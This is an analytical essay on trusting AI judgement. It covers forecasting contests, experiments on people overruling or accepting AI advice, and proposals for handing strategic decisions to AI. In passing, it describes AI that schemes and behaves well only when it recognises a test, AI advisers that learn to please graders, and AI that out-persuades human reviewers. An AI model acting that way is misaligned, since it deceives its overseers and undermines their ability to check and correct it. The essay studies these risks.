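The gap closed sooner than that suggests. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −20.0 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025. In the January to April 2026 tournament, it scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros won narrowly, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually scored higher than every bot, although Metaculus cautions that individual rankings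 depend more on chance.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

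A forecasting cup ranking can overstate an entrant's skill when most of the field skips many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The cup's human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate and continually updated test. Around the same time, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said the very best humans might still be slightly ahead, but quoted some of them as no longer confident of winning.

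Even when the AI is only as accurate as human forecasters, it is faster and cheaper. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry could afford to ask the AI about hundreds of versions of its plan.

It would then be asking a different kind of question from those in the cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates forecasts of what will happen from conditional forecasts of what will happen if something else does. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional forecasts. The experts interviewed for the essay thought AI was improving gradually but still behind top human forecasters.

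A minister needs to know what her choice would cause, and even a good conditional forecast may not show this. She is more likely to release the mosquitoes if the survey finds the bats thriving. A forecaster could therefore correctly expect more bats after a release than without one, even if the release itself would kill some of them. Nobody can replay the island's history to check the effect of the release. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to overcome this problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

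The cup's forecasts also extend only about four months ahead, which is far too short to cover the effects on the bats. A forecaster at Mantic, one of the AI companies, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A person who reviews AI advice can make the result worse by overruling good advice, or can fail to catch bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people fail to catch bad advice, in three experiments using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a lake on day 48. When asked on which day it covered half the lake, many people say day 24, but the answer is day 47.

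Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with equal confidence. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how many puzzles people solved, including puzzles where they ignored the chatbot.

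| Experiment | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. They also made people much better at solving the puzzles without AI. But wrong advice still lowered these participants' accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone.

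Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates it. More than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, so some people who gave the same tempting wrong answer as the AI would have done so anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

The same results can be used to estimate when these people would have been worth having. If the chatbot had been right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people had used it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy would have been:

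0.710*q* + 0.315(1 − *q*)

That is better than people alone if *q* is above about 36%, and better than the chatbot alone only if *q* is below about 52%. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have been right 69% of the time. People might consult a reliable chatbot more often than this one, which would raise that figure. Still, people using the chatbot do better than either alone only in the narrow range where the chatbot is about as unreliable as the people.

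Experts also accept bad advice. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

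Other radiologists made the opposite mistake by giving the AI's predictions too little weight, so seeing them did not improve their average accuracy. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would have helped this group but hurt the ones who were shown misleading suggestions. Both groups lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### When a reviewer helps

A person improves on an AI's judgement when her errors differ from the AI's and she can tell which cases she judges better. Suppose a ministry must predict whether a mosquito species will return next year to each of 100 survey sites. The AI predicts 90 correctly, and an ecologist working alone predicts 80 correctly.

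| | Their errors are unrelated | Their errors mostly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the ecologist right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Best possible joint result | 98 | 92 |

She can improve on the AI's results only at sites where she avoids its errors. If they mostly make the same errors, she would gain only two sites even if she always knew when to overrule the AI.

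How much of the possible gain she achieves depends on what she does when she and the AI disagree. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 26 sites, and the AI is right about 18 of those. The result falls to 80 if she always follows her own view and to 85 if she tosses a coin. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, although her record gives her no general reason to think she is the one who is right.

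In symbols, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she correctly overrules a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers, she helps when:

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

A person who can overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time will improve on its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a mistake as to overrule a right answer. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

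The ecologist can therefore start to lower the joint score as the AI improves, even if her own judgement stays the same. Suppose she overrules the AI in 6 of the 8 cases where only she is right, and in 3 of the 18 where only the AI is right. Together they are then right about 93 sites. If a new version of the AI is right about 99 sites and she goes on judging in the same way, she will correct an average of 0.6 mistakes and introduce 3.3. Once the AI is right more than about 95% of the time, she will introduce more mistakes than she corrects. She should then overrule it only when she has something like a broken leg, a decisive fact that she knows the AI lacked.

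The rule changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. In this example the ecologist catches 0.6 mistakes for every 3.3 she introduces, so she would still be worth keeping as a reviewer of the 99% system if a mistake she caught did more than 5.5 times as much harm as one she introduced. That may be true if she prevents disasters and causes only needless delays. A ministry could get some of this benefit by letting her stop a release but not order one that the AI had advised against.

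For numerical forecasts, averaging the two estimates can partly replace choosing between them. If the AI's estimates of bat numbers are typically off by 10% and hers by 15%, and their errors are unrelated, a weighted average that gives her estimate 31% of the weight is typically off by only 8.3%. Her estimates improve the result even if she doesn't know which of them are good. But she has to form her own estimate before she sees the AI's, and the benefit disappears if the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.67. Averaging also helps groups of bots. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

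### What fades first

An ecologist who relies on AI may keep her general knowledge for years but lose her sense of when to overrule the AI. In the next table, she always judges 80 sites correctly without help and the AI judges 90 correctly. Only how well she handles their disagreements changes.

| How she handles disagreements | AI mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
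| In practice | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Slightly out of practice | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| More out of practice | 4 | 6 | 88 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Three worse choices in a hundred cases are enough to cancel her contribution. A test of her unaided forecasting would show no decline, because she would still get 80 right.

This part of her skill may well fade early. She learns when to overrule the AI by forming her own view, disagreeing, and finding out who was right. If she reads the AI's answer first and agrees, she gets none of that practice, even though she still reads about mosquitoes all day. As the AI improves, she also has fewer of its mistakes to learn from. Earlier experiments fit this pattern, since the programmers who learned a new library with AI lagged most in debugging.

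A person using a chatbot is unlikely to feel less confident when its answers are wrong. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who had a chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, though about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

No study has yet followed reviewers long enough to see which ability they lose first, so this order is an inference. Her errors could also quickly become more like the AI's if she starts to think about every problem the way the AI presents it.

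The ministry can test the ecologist by inserting known mistakes into the AI's forecasts, as Margondai and colleagues recommend for organisations in general, and counting how many she catches. It also needs to count how many sound forecasts she rejects, or it will reward an ecologist who objects to everything.

### When past scores stop applying

A track record predicts accuracy only on cases like those in the record. The AI might be right about 95% of familiar sites and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the ecologist is right about 80% of both. If only 5% of sites are unfamiliar, the AI scores 93% overall and she scores 80%, so the ministry sensibly follows the AI. If a gene drive then changes how the mosquitoes breed and makes 60% of sites unfamiliar, the AI's accuracy falls to 74%, below hers, even though each is as accurate as before on each kind of site. The ministry could not see this in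 its records until the first results came in, and if it had stopped asking for her forecasts by then, it would have nothing to compare the AI's with.

Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history. Such exceptional records need particular care, because the top few of a very large number of traders will include some who were lucky as well as good.

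People don't necessarily forecast better than AI when conditions are new. The best AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Todd found that superforecasters did too. In the summer of 2026 both groups gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The proof prepared with Claude came in November, though it still awaits official recognition. Astral Codex Ten suggests that good forecasters may do badly on AI progress because they start from how often things have happened in the past, which works well in most fields. Some experts reply that the forecasters made a single mistake about the speed of AI and repeated it across many related questions, and expect them to do better in future.

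On either view, the error would have been hard to predict from the forecasters' excellent scores on elections and oil prices. The island's records will contain no gene drive releases, so the ministry's closest available test is to score its ecologists and the AI separately on past upheavals, such as the arrival of a new mosquito species or the first year of a spraying campaign, and see which did better when the old patterns no longer held.

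## Trusting AI judgement where nobody can check the answer

The ministry can check forecasts of mosquito numbers against later counts, but it can hardly check the minister's final choice in the same way. This is because the effects on the bats may take decades to appear, she can make the choice only once, and two citizens who agree on all the effects on people and bats may still disagree about whether she chose well.

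Nobody can readily check most long-term strategy, and checking it can be as hard as doing it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt expects that some projects that would take people years to carry out would also take them years, or at least many months, to verify. He adds that in philosophy, even a great deal of extra effort may not produce a reliable answer.

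Even if outcomes arrived promptly, there would be too few of them. Suppose an AI strategist is right 70% of the time and a council of experts 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The ministry would have to score both on about 360 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five major decisions a year, the AI would be obsolete well before the 72 years this would take.

AI has made progress on research that people can score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such problems, but cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Such research includes deciding what a good score on a stand-in measure implies about an AI's real aims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that on such tasks AI agents will produce convincing research with systematic errors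 that nobody notices, even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage.

### Judging the judge

If a minister wants AI advice about a gene drive because she doubts her own judgement on it, she still has to use that judgement to decide whether to rely on the advice.

The same circularity affects the people who train and test AI. Suppose a panel of experts grades an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions about strategy, and the experts are right 60% of the time. If they mark an answer correct whenever they agree with it, an AI that is always right will score 60%, and one that copies the experts will score 100%. A developer who trained an AI on these grades would teach it to copy the experts. Greenblatt warns of this risk in any test that relies on human judgement, though he thinks researchers could get some evidence of whether it is happening.

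People can partly judge an AI's answer even when they cannot check it. They often recognise a good argument that they could not have produced. Experts can also grade an AI on how it handles evidence, rather than on whether they like its conclusion. Both take some skill, but less than answering the question would.

Answers to philosophical questions are the hardest to check against outside evidence. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AI systems will face some philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism that AI could become good at such questions. Philosophy needs no experiments, so it might advance quickly, and AI could plausibly imitate whatever lets people gain philosophical knowledge. But these reasons wouldn't help the minister choose between two capable AI systems that gave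 her opposite answers about the moral value of a species.

### Greenblatt's conditions for a handoff

Greenblatt uses "full deference" to mean that AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and deciding strategy. People would keep control of long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI would also have to be corrigible, meaning it would let authorised people correct it or shut it down, and would not manipulate them.

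He considers letting people make the final strategic decisions too, but doubts that this would make it much safer to use a worse AI. A leader who chooses between options that an AI has selected and described depends on it almost as much as one who lets it choose.

He would hand over to AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and only slightly above the minimum needed for the job. A weaker system is less likely to scheme and easier for people to oversee. He also expects it to be fast enough. Suppose people need three months to make the handoff safe, and the AI then has to do work that would take humans two years. At 20 times human speed, the whole process takes about 4.2 months. At 500 times human speed, it takes just over three, so a system 25 times as fast shortens the process by only about a quarter. The first system could also study whether and when to hand over to a stronger one.

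Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI must be to do the job. It might need to learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could train on far more material than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become much more capable than people. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

The AI would have to match leading experts at anticipating safety problems, working through confusing conceptual questions, and making strategic choices with little feedback. It would also have to try its best when nobody could tell whether it had. Greenblatt's baseline is that its work should be as acceptable as the work of a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies might have to maintain that standard for months, running at perhaps 50 times human speed, without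 reinforcing one another's delusions.

Human experts disagree sharply about AI safety, but Greenblatt argues that many thoughtful ones would do well enough, so an AI might only need to match them. Worse judgement within the range of those experts might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't think it would greatly increase the danger if the AI had a moderate amount of time. His argument is more persuasive for research, where people can abandon a bad idea, than for releasing a gene drive, which they can't undo.

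### Testing for work that nobody can check

Greenblatt assumes that developers have used other methods to rule out scheming before they rely on tests of behaviour. That is a large assumption, because a scheming AI would try to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

If it holds, developers could withhold a field's known results from an AI and see whether it rediscovers them. Greenblatt suggests string theory as one such field. They could also test the AI on difficult conceptual research that organisations never published, so it could not have read the answers. Other tests would give the AI real but less dangerous projects, or an easy opportunity to cheat.

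None of these tests covers the exact work that people can't check, so developers would also need to know how well good behaviour carries over to it. Greenblatt proposes weakening the supervision during training and then measuring the AI on harder tasks. For example, researchers might train one version on tasks that take people a day and another on tasks that take a month, then put great effort into checking both versions on tasks that take a year. If both report their mistakes honestly 95% of the time, developers have some reason to expect honesty on longer tasks too. If the version trained on day-long tasks does so only 70% of the time, its honesty depends on close supervision, and developers should expect trouble on work that people can't supervise.

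AI may be harder to test on strategy than on research, because there are fewer suitable historical examples. If only tests of strategic judgement were missing, Greenblatt would let people keep making strategic decisions temporarily while AI did the rest. People would then need to maintain their strategic judgement longer than many of their technical skills.

His plan also requires people who can design revealing tests and notice when a system has only learned to pass them. It could fail if a schemer passed undetected, if the tests measured agreement with human errors, or if good behaviour on a six-month project did not continue on a much larger one. He thinks tests can guide improvements but doesn't expect them to provide high assurance.

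### Early systems that improve later ones

The first AI need not be perfect if it can build better successors. Greenblatt hopes that a sufficiently aligned, wise and competent system would build a successor with more of these qualities, which would then do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference".

A simple model shows why the starting point could matter so much. Suppose a system has *F* serious flaws in its judgement, and that these flaws also make it worse at finding flaws. It corrects a share 1 − *F*/20 of them in its successor, or none if *F* is 20 or more, and accidentally adds three new ones. As long as *F* is below 20, the next system has:

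*F*²/20 + 3 flaws

| Flaws at the start | After 1 generation | After 4 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| 17 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 40.2 |

In this model, a system that starts with 16 flaws leads to much better successors, while one that starts with 17 leads to much worse ones. Someone who examined only the first two generations would see little change in either case. The boundary is at about 16.3 flaws, but a real developer wouldn't know where it was or be able to count flaws so exactly.

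Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it's unclear how it works or how easy it is to reach. If the AI systems get a good start, he thinks they have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month. This estimate doesn't cover how likely a good start is.

### Doing it in a rush

The plan is meant mainly for a company that has little time, but Greenblatt warns that a rushed handoff would be extremely dangerous, and he would much prefer to buy more time for safety work. He expects that doing all the testing in a few months would probably be "a huge mess", and that a few years would make it much easier. The work depends on human labour and good research taste, which AI can't easily replace before anyone knows whether to trust it.

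A developer that believes a reckless rival is about to overtake it may also hand over to an AI system it would otherwise reject. Greenblatt accepts that, with little enough time, a desperate handoff could make sense even if the AI is probably scheming. The decision then depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is, which is another strategic judgement that nobody can check in time.

Company leaders could also waste good advice. An honest AI with sound judgement might tell them that their company had been reckless and should slow down. Greenblatt worries that they might ignore this, or train the AI not to mention it. To benefit, they would need the skill to recognise good advice and the character to accept it when it is unwelcome.

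### Practising on questions that people can grade

The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* proposes training AI advisers to seek the truth on questions that people can grade, then trusting them on harder ones. Graders would reward an adviser for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties. They would choose topics on which they had no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid topics such as gun laws.

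Developers would train several advisers in slightly different ways to reduce the effect of any one grader's bias. For a question such as whether to release a new model, this "parliament" would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results, and give a combined answer. According to the post, developers should follow the advice if it is better than the conclusion people would otherwise reach, even if it isn't perfect.

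The graders therefore need to recognise good reasoning about questions they can't yet answer. This is easier than answering them, but graders may still reward an argument that merely sounds careful. An adviser trained this way might learn to seek the truth, or it might learn to make its reasoning look good to graders. Both kinds of adviser would do well on the practice questions, but on a question about the minimum wage, the second might tell politicians what they want to hear.

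To check for this, the post suggests withholding everything published after 2020 and asking advisers to forecast later events or discover later research results. The test is most informative on questions that experts got wrong. Suppose later events showed that experts were right about 80 of 100 questions. An adviser that had only learned to imitate experts would also get 80 right, and that high overall score could hide its failure on all of the other 20. Those 20 questions would provide most of the evidence about whether an adviser could do better than experts.

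Several readers of the post doubted the step from easy questions to hard ones. One pointed out that the most troublesome AI work is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work. Another said that an AI could behave well only on work that people already know how to grade, and that its knowledge would have to be severely restricted to stop it telling such work apart from original research. The post accepts that the method fails if the advisers are seriously misaligned, and proposes that they monitor one another for signs of misalignment. That would help little if they were all misaligned in the same way.

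*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes two ways to train AI for work that is hard to supervise. One relies on good behaviour carrying over from easier tasks, as the forum post does. The other breaks a hard task into parts that people can evaluate more easily. Both still have unsolved problems. With the second, a reviewer might approve every part of a plan for the gene drive without noticing that it never considered a different way to fight malaria.

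### When an AI counts as an authority

Philosophers have long asked when a person should accept an expert's word, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks the same about AI. Under the definition he adopts, an epistemic authority is much better placed than another person to know about a particular subject at a particular time, and is able and prepared to help that person. The person must also correctly recognise this. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify, even if they have no beliefs.

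Preemptionism is the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. If an AI is right more often than a doctor, she will usually be less accurate if she mixes her opinion with its answer than if she simply accepts it. Lange rejects this view for AI. A system with an excellent record may still have missed something, and its users may assume that it has considered everything they know. It may also shape the information they see, making it harder for them to notice when they should stop trusting it. And if it gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own won't understand the basis for its conclusion.

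He proposes that people treat the AI's answer as strong evidence alongside their own reasons. They should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI;
- the AI shows a systematic bias or keeps making the same mistake;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
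- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Someone who follows these rules must know enough to notice an unusual case or a missing fact. She also needs restraint, because experts who can overrule a formula often do so too readily, as the scored comparisons showed. Lange expects his approach to limit the loss of expertise by keeping people involved. This may fail if good reasons not to defer are rare, because people would then get little practice at recognising them.

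The rules are also much more useful for reading a chest scan than for choosing a long-term strategy. Lange thinks few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities, though some medical imaging systems come close. Nobody has validated an AI on gene drive releases, so the minister would have to reconsider her deference before she reached the other three conditions. She also couldn't easily use the formal condition of total trust, because she would need to know how the AI's expectations relate to the truth.

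A related compromise is the principle of epistemic heed, under which people reason for themselves as far as possible while paying careful attention to a superior AI whenever they can. The minister would reach her own conclusion, study the AI's answer and reasons, and compare the two. If they disagreed, she would take the AI's view seriously and tend to follow it when the AI was clearly superior.

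Thinking through an AI's judgement before accepting it takes time, as well as the ability to reason independently and to understand someone else's argument. Critics could reply that if the AI is right, the extra thought won't improve the decision. Defenders say it is slower but exercises the mind, much as walking instead of driving exercises the body.

The principle assumes a superintelligence free of the faults of present systems, so whenever the minister disagreed with it, she would be wrong and could learn from her mistake. If the AI were imperfect, the same habit could lead her to copy its mistakes. She might also start following the AI every time and form her own view only as a formality.

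### Pressure on human checking

All these proposals rely, at least at the start, on people noticing when something is wrong. But long use of AI agents weakens this ability, or, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless human review could also make the AI worse. Developers often train systems on signs of user approval, and a tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count this as success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next review even less careful. The warning combines findings from earlier studies, and Mitchell and colleagues do not report an experiment showing the whole cycle.

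Even an alert reviewer can be talked out of a correct objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them.

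The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

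The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters. A ministry could impose similar limits by asking for a short written case and giving reviewers several days to read it. But even the limited AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

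These experiments tested members of the public discussing politics, so they don't show how often an AI could mislead an ecologist about her own subject. People who knew more about an issue were somewhat better protected, as the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 among less knowledgeable people. A change of mind doesn't mean that someone was misled, because the AI may have given good reasons. But a minister can't treat being convinced by an AI as evidence that it was right.

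### AI tools that help people check

AI can also help people review AI work. One system might look for the weakest assumption in another's plan, or trace each factual claim to its source. Software can check some properties of an AI agent's work, which leaves people more time for the parts that need judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but don't think they are enough. An explanation helps only someone with the attention and knowledge to examine it. It can also be wrong, or draw the reader toward the AI's answer before she has formed her own. They want employers to limit long review sessions, have staff regularly practise without AI, and appoint reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

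How much AI helps also depends on how much of the review it can speed up. Suppose 90% of the work of reviewing the gene drive plan is checking facts and calculations, and AI makes that part 100 times faster. The whole review then becomes about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% still takes people as long as before. That 10% might include asking whether the plan has ignored a better option. Greenblatt likewise doubts that better tools will greatly speed up review in every important field.

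As with human reviewers, a second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and their agreement may make the person reviewing the plan overconfident.

### Signs for keeping, sharing or ceding a decision

A ministry doesn't have to treat every decision the same way. Greenblatt expects people to defer to AI on some tasks well before a full handoff, and Lange's four situations give reasons to reconsider. The signs below draw on both. They are proposals, and nobody has shown that people who follow them make better decisions.

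| What to examine | Signs for keeping it | Signs for sharing it | Signs for ceding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's record | None on similar decisions | Good on related questions | Better than people's on similar decisions, including some that experts got wrong |
| Missing information | People know important facts that the AI can't use | People may notice facts that the AI has missed | The AI has everything that people would use |
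| Other reliable judges | They disagree, and nobody knows why | They agree on the facts but recommend different actions | They agree after working independently |
| A mistake | People could not undo it | People could stop partway | People could correct it cheaply |
| The aims | The people affected disagree about them | They agree on the aims but not on every trade-off | They have agreed on clear aims |

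People could keep a decision by using AI as one source of advice and making the choice themselves. They could share it by giving themselves and the AI a veto each, or by writing down their own options before the AI designs others. Or they could cede it by letting the AI decide, while reviewing samples of its choices and retaining the power to take the task back.

Sharing the decision works only if the human reviewers are competent. If they miss most of the mistakes that the ministry plants in the AI's work, the decision is not really shared. Their failure is not a reason to trust the AI more. The ministry could instead retrain them, find other reviewers, or postpone the decision if it can wait.

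The signs can also make people too cautious. Most strategic decisions are new and hard to undo, so people might keep all of them for themselves even after AI had become much better at making them. If this delayed a good release, people on the island would go on dying of malaria. The minister can reduce this harm by dividing the decision. She might let the AI choose survey sites, since a poor choice wastes only a few weeks, and work with it on the design of the gene drive. She would keep the decision to release the mosquitoes for now, but set a date for reconsidering this and list the test results that would persuade her to share the decision with the AI.

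## Whether people should stay in charge if AI judges better

Suppose the ministry keeps scoring its AI for twenty years, and by then nobody doubts that it has better judgment than the minister, both about mosquitoes and about what matters. Human checks would then add more mistakes than they removed. The island might still train people to take over if the system failed, but that wouldn't justify letting them make the decisions while it works. Anyone who still wants people to decide needs a reason other than that people decide better.

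### The case for a handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. AI could be more virtuous than people, because evolution shaped people without regard for morality, while developers can aim for good character. It could also be far more intelligent, which would help with problems such as stopping a small group from threatening a civilisation spread across galaxies, and it could respond to some threats faster than any person can think. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were consistent enough for the job.

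The proposal doesn't cover every kind of AI. Bentham's Bulldog fears handing control to systems that merely maximise profit or that lock in the moral beliefs of the early twenty-first century. The AI in charge should keep weighing moral arguments and sometimes change its priorities as a result.

Much of the case against keeping people in charge rests on a guess about how much value would be lost. In the best future, whoever is in charge pursues the right values. In a compromise future, they balance the reasonable moral theories against one another. In an unguided future, they pursue no values in particular, much as the world does now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise future is worth less than a tenth of the best one, and an unguided future less than a tenth of a compromise. Human control would probably lead to an unguided future, which by these estimates would be worth less than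 1% of the best one.

One reason for such low figures is that moral theories disagree about what to aim for. In population ethics, totalism ranks futures by their total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. A vast population with lives barely worth living could be ideal under totalism but worse than no population at all under a critical-level theory. People who never settle the question are unlikely to end up near the best future on either view.

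Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people would act on good moral advice. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up. Governments would probably ignore a superintelligent adviser that told them to take seriously the suffering of wild animals or of digital minds, which may one day vastly outnumber people. The adviser's most important corrections might also be the least welcome, because people have already made the moral changes they found easy.

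The argument depends most on a guess about how good a human-run future would be. Suppose a successful handoff to AI leads to the best possible future and a failed one is worth nothing. If a human-run future is worth 1% of the best one, a handoff with a 2% chance of success is better than keeping control. If it is worth half, the handoff needs a better than even chance. Someone who thinks a good future mainly requires free and healthy people on one planet would value a human-run future even more highly, because people could achieve that without settling population ethics or using distant galaxies well.

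### Six conditions, and the question of when

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose gambling on a 2% chance. Before people hand over most critical decisions, AI should meet six conditions:

- alignment, with strong evidence that it has no hidden aims;
- philosophical aptitude, including a real interest in finding moral truths and a willingness to change its mind;
- no lock-in, so that it goes on revising its values when it has good reason to;
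- coherence, meaning stable preferences that don't shift from one conversation to the next;
- intelligence that matches the decisions it takes on, and immense superiority to people before it takes on most of them;
- testing, first on lower-stakes work such as running a company, and then in a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Philosophical aptitude is probably the hardest of an AI's abilities to establish. Bentham's Bulldog suggests benchmarks and a survey asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best people. Because philosophers disagree about population ethics, they would have to judge the AI's reasoning, and they could do that only if they had kept up their own reasoning skills.

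The essay is mainly about whether to hand control to AI, and covers when to do so in much less depth. It responds to the worry about misaligned AI by arguing that in, for example, 500 years, people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. A reader could accept the whole argument and still want people to stay in charge, and stay good at it, for decades. The argument for an early handoff under competition is separate, because it depends on there being a reckless rival.

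The two questions are connected because preventing a handoff in the short term could make it less likely ever to happen, which is why Bentham's Bulldog is wary of measures that do so. Suppose a handoff now has a 60% chance of going well, one in twenty years has a 90% chance, and failure is again worth nothing. If a human-run future is worth 1% of the best future, waiting is better as long as people are more than about 66% likely to hand off in the end. If it is worth half of the best, that threshold falls to 25%. These figures leave out what the world loses during the twenty years, which is small if nearly all the value lies in the distant future.

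Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to eventually make most important decisions, whatever people prefer, because it will be so much more capable. On that view, people can choose only the kind of handoff. Mowshowitz also sees no stable way to keep control of superintelligent AI, but would therefore rather not build it.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a loss of human control could be catastrophic even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. Firms, for example, have to sell people what they want and pay them to produce it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century.

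Governments depend on people too. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. But even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and policed the streets, governments would lose these reasons to care what citizens wanted. AI surveillance might also let them stop a protest before it grew.

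People might not notice at first that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for when people live well but have less and less influence over the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

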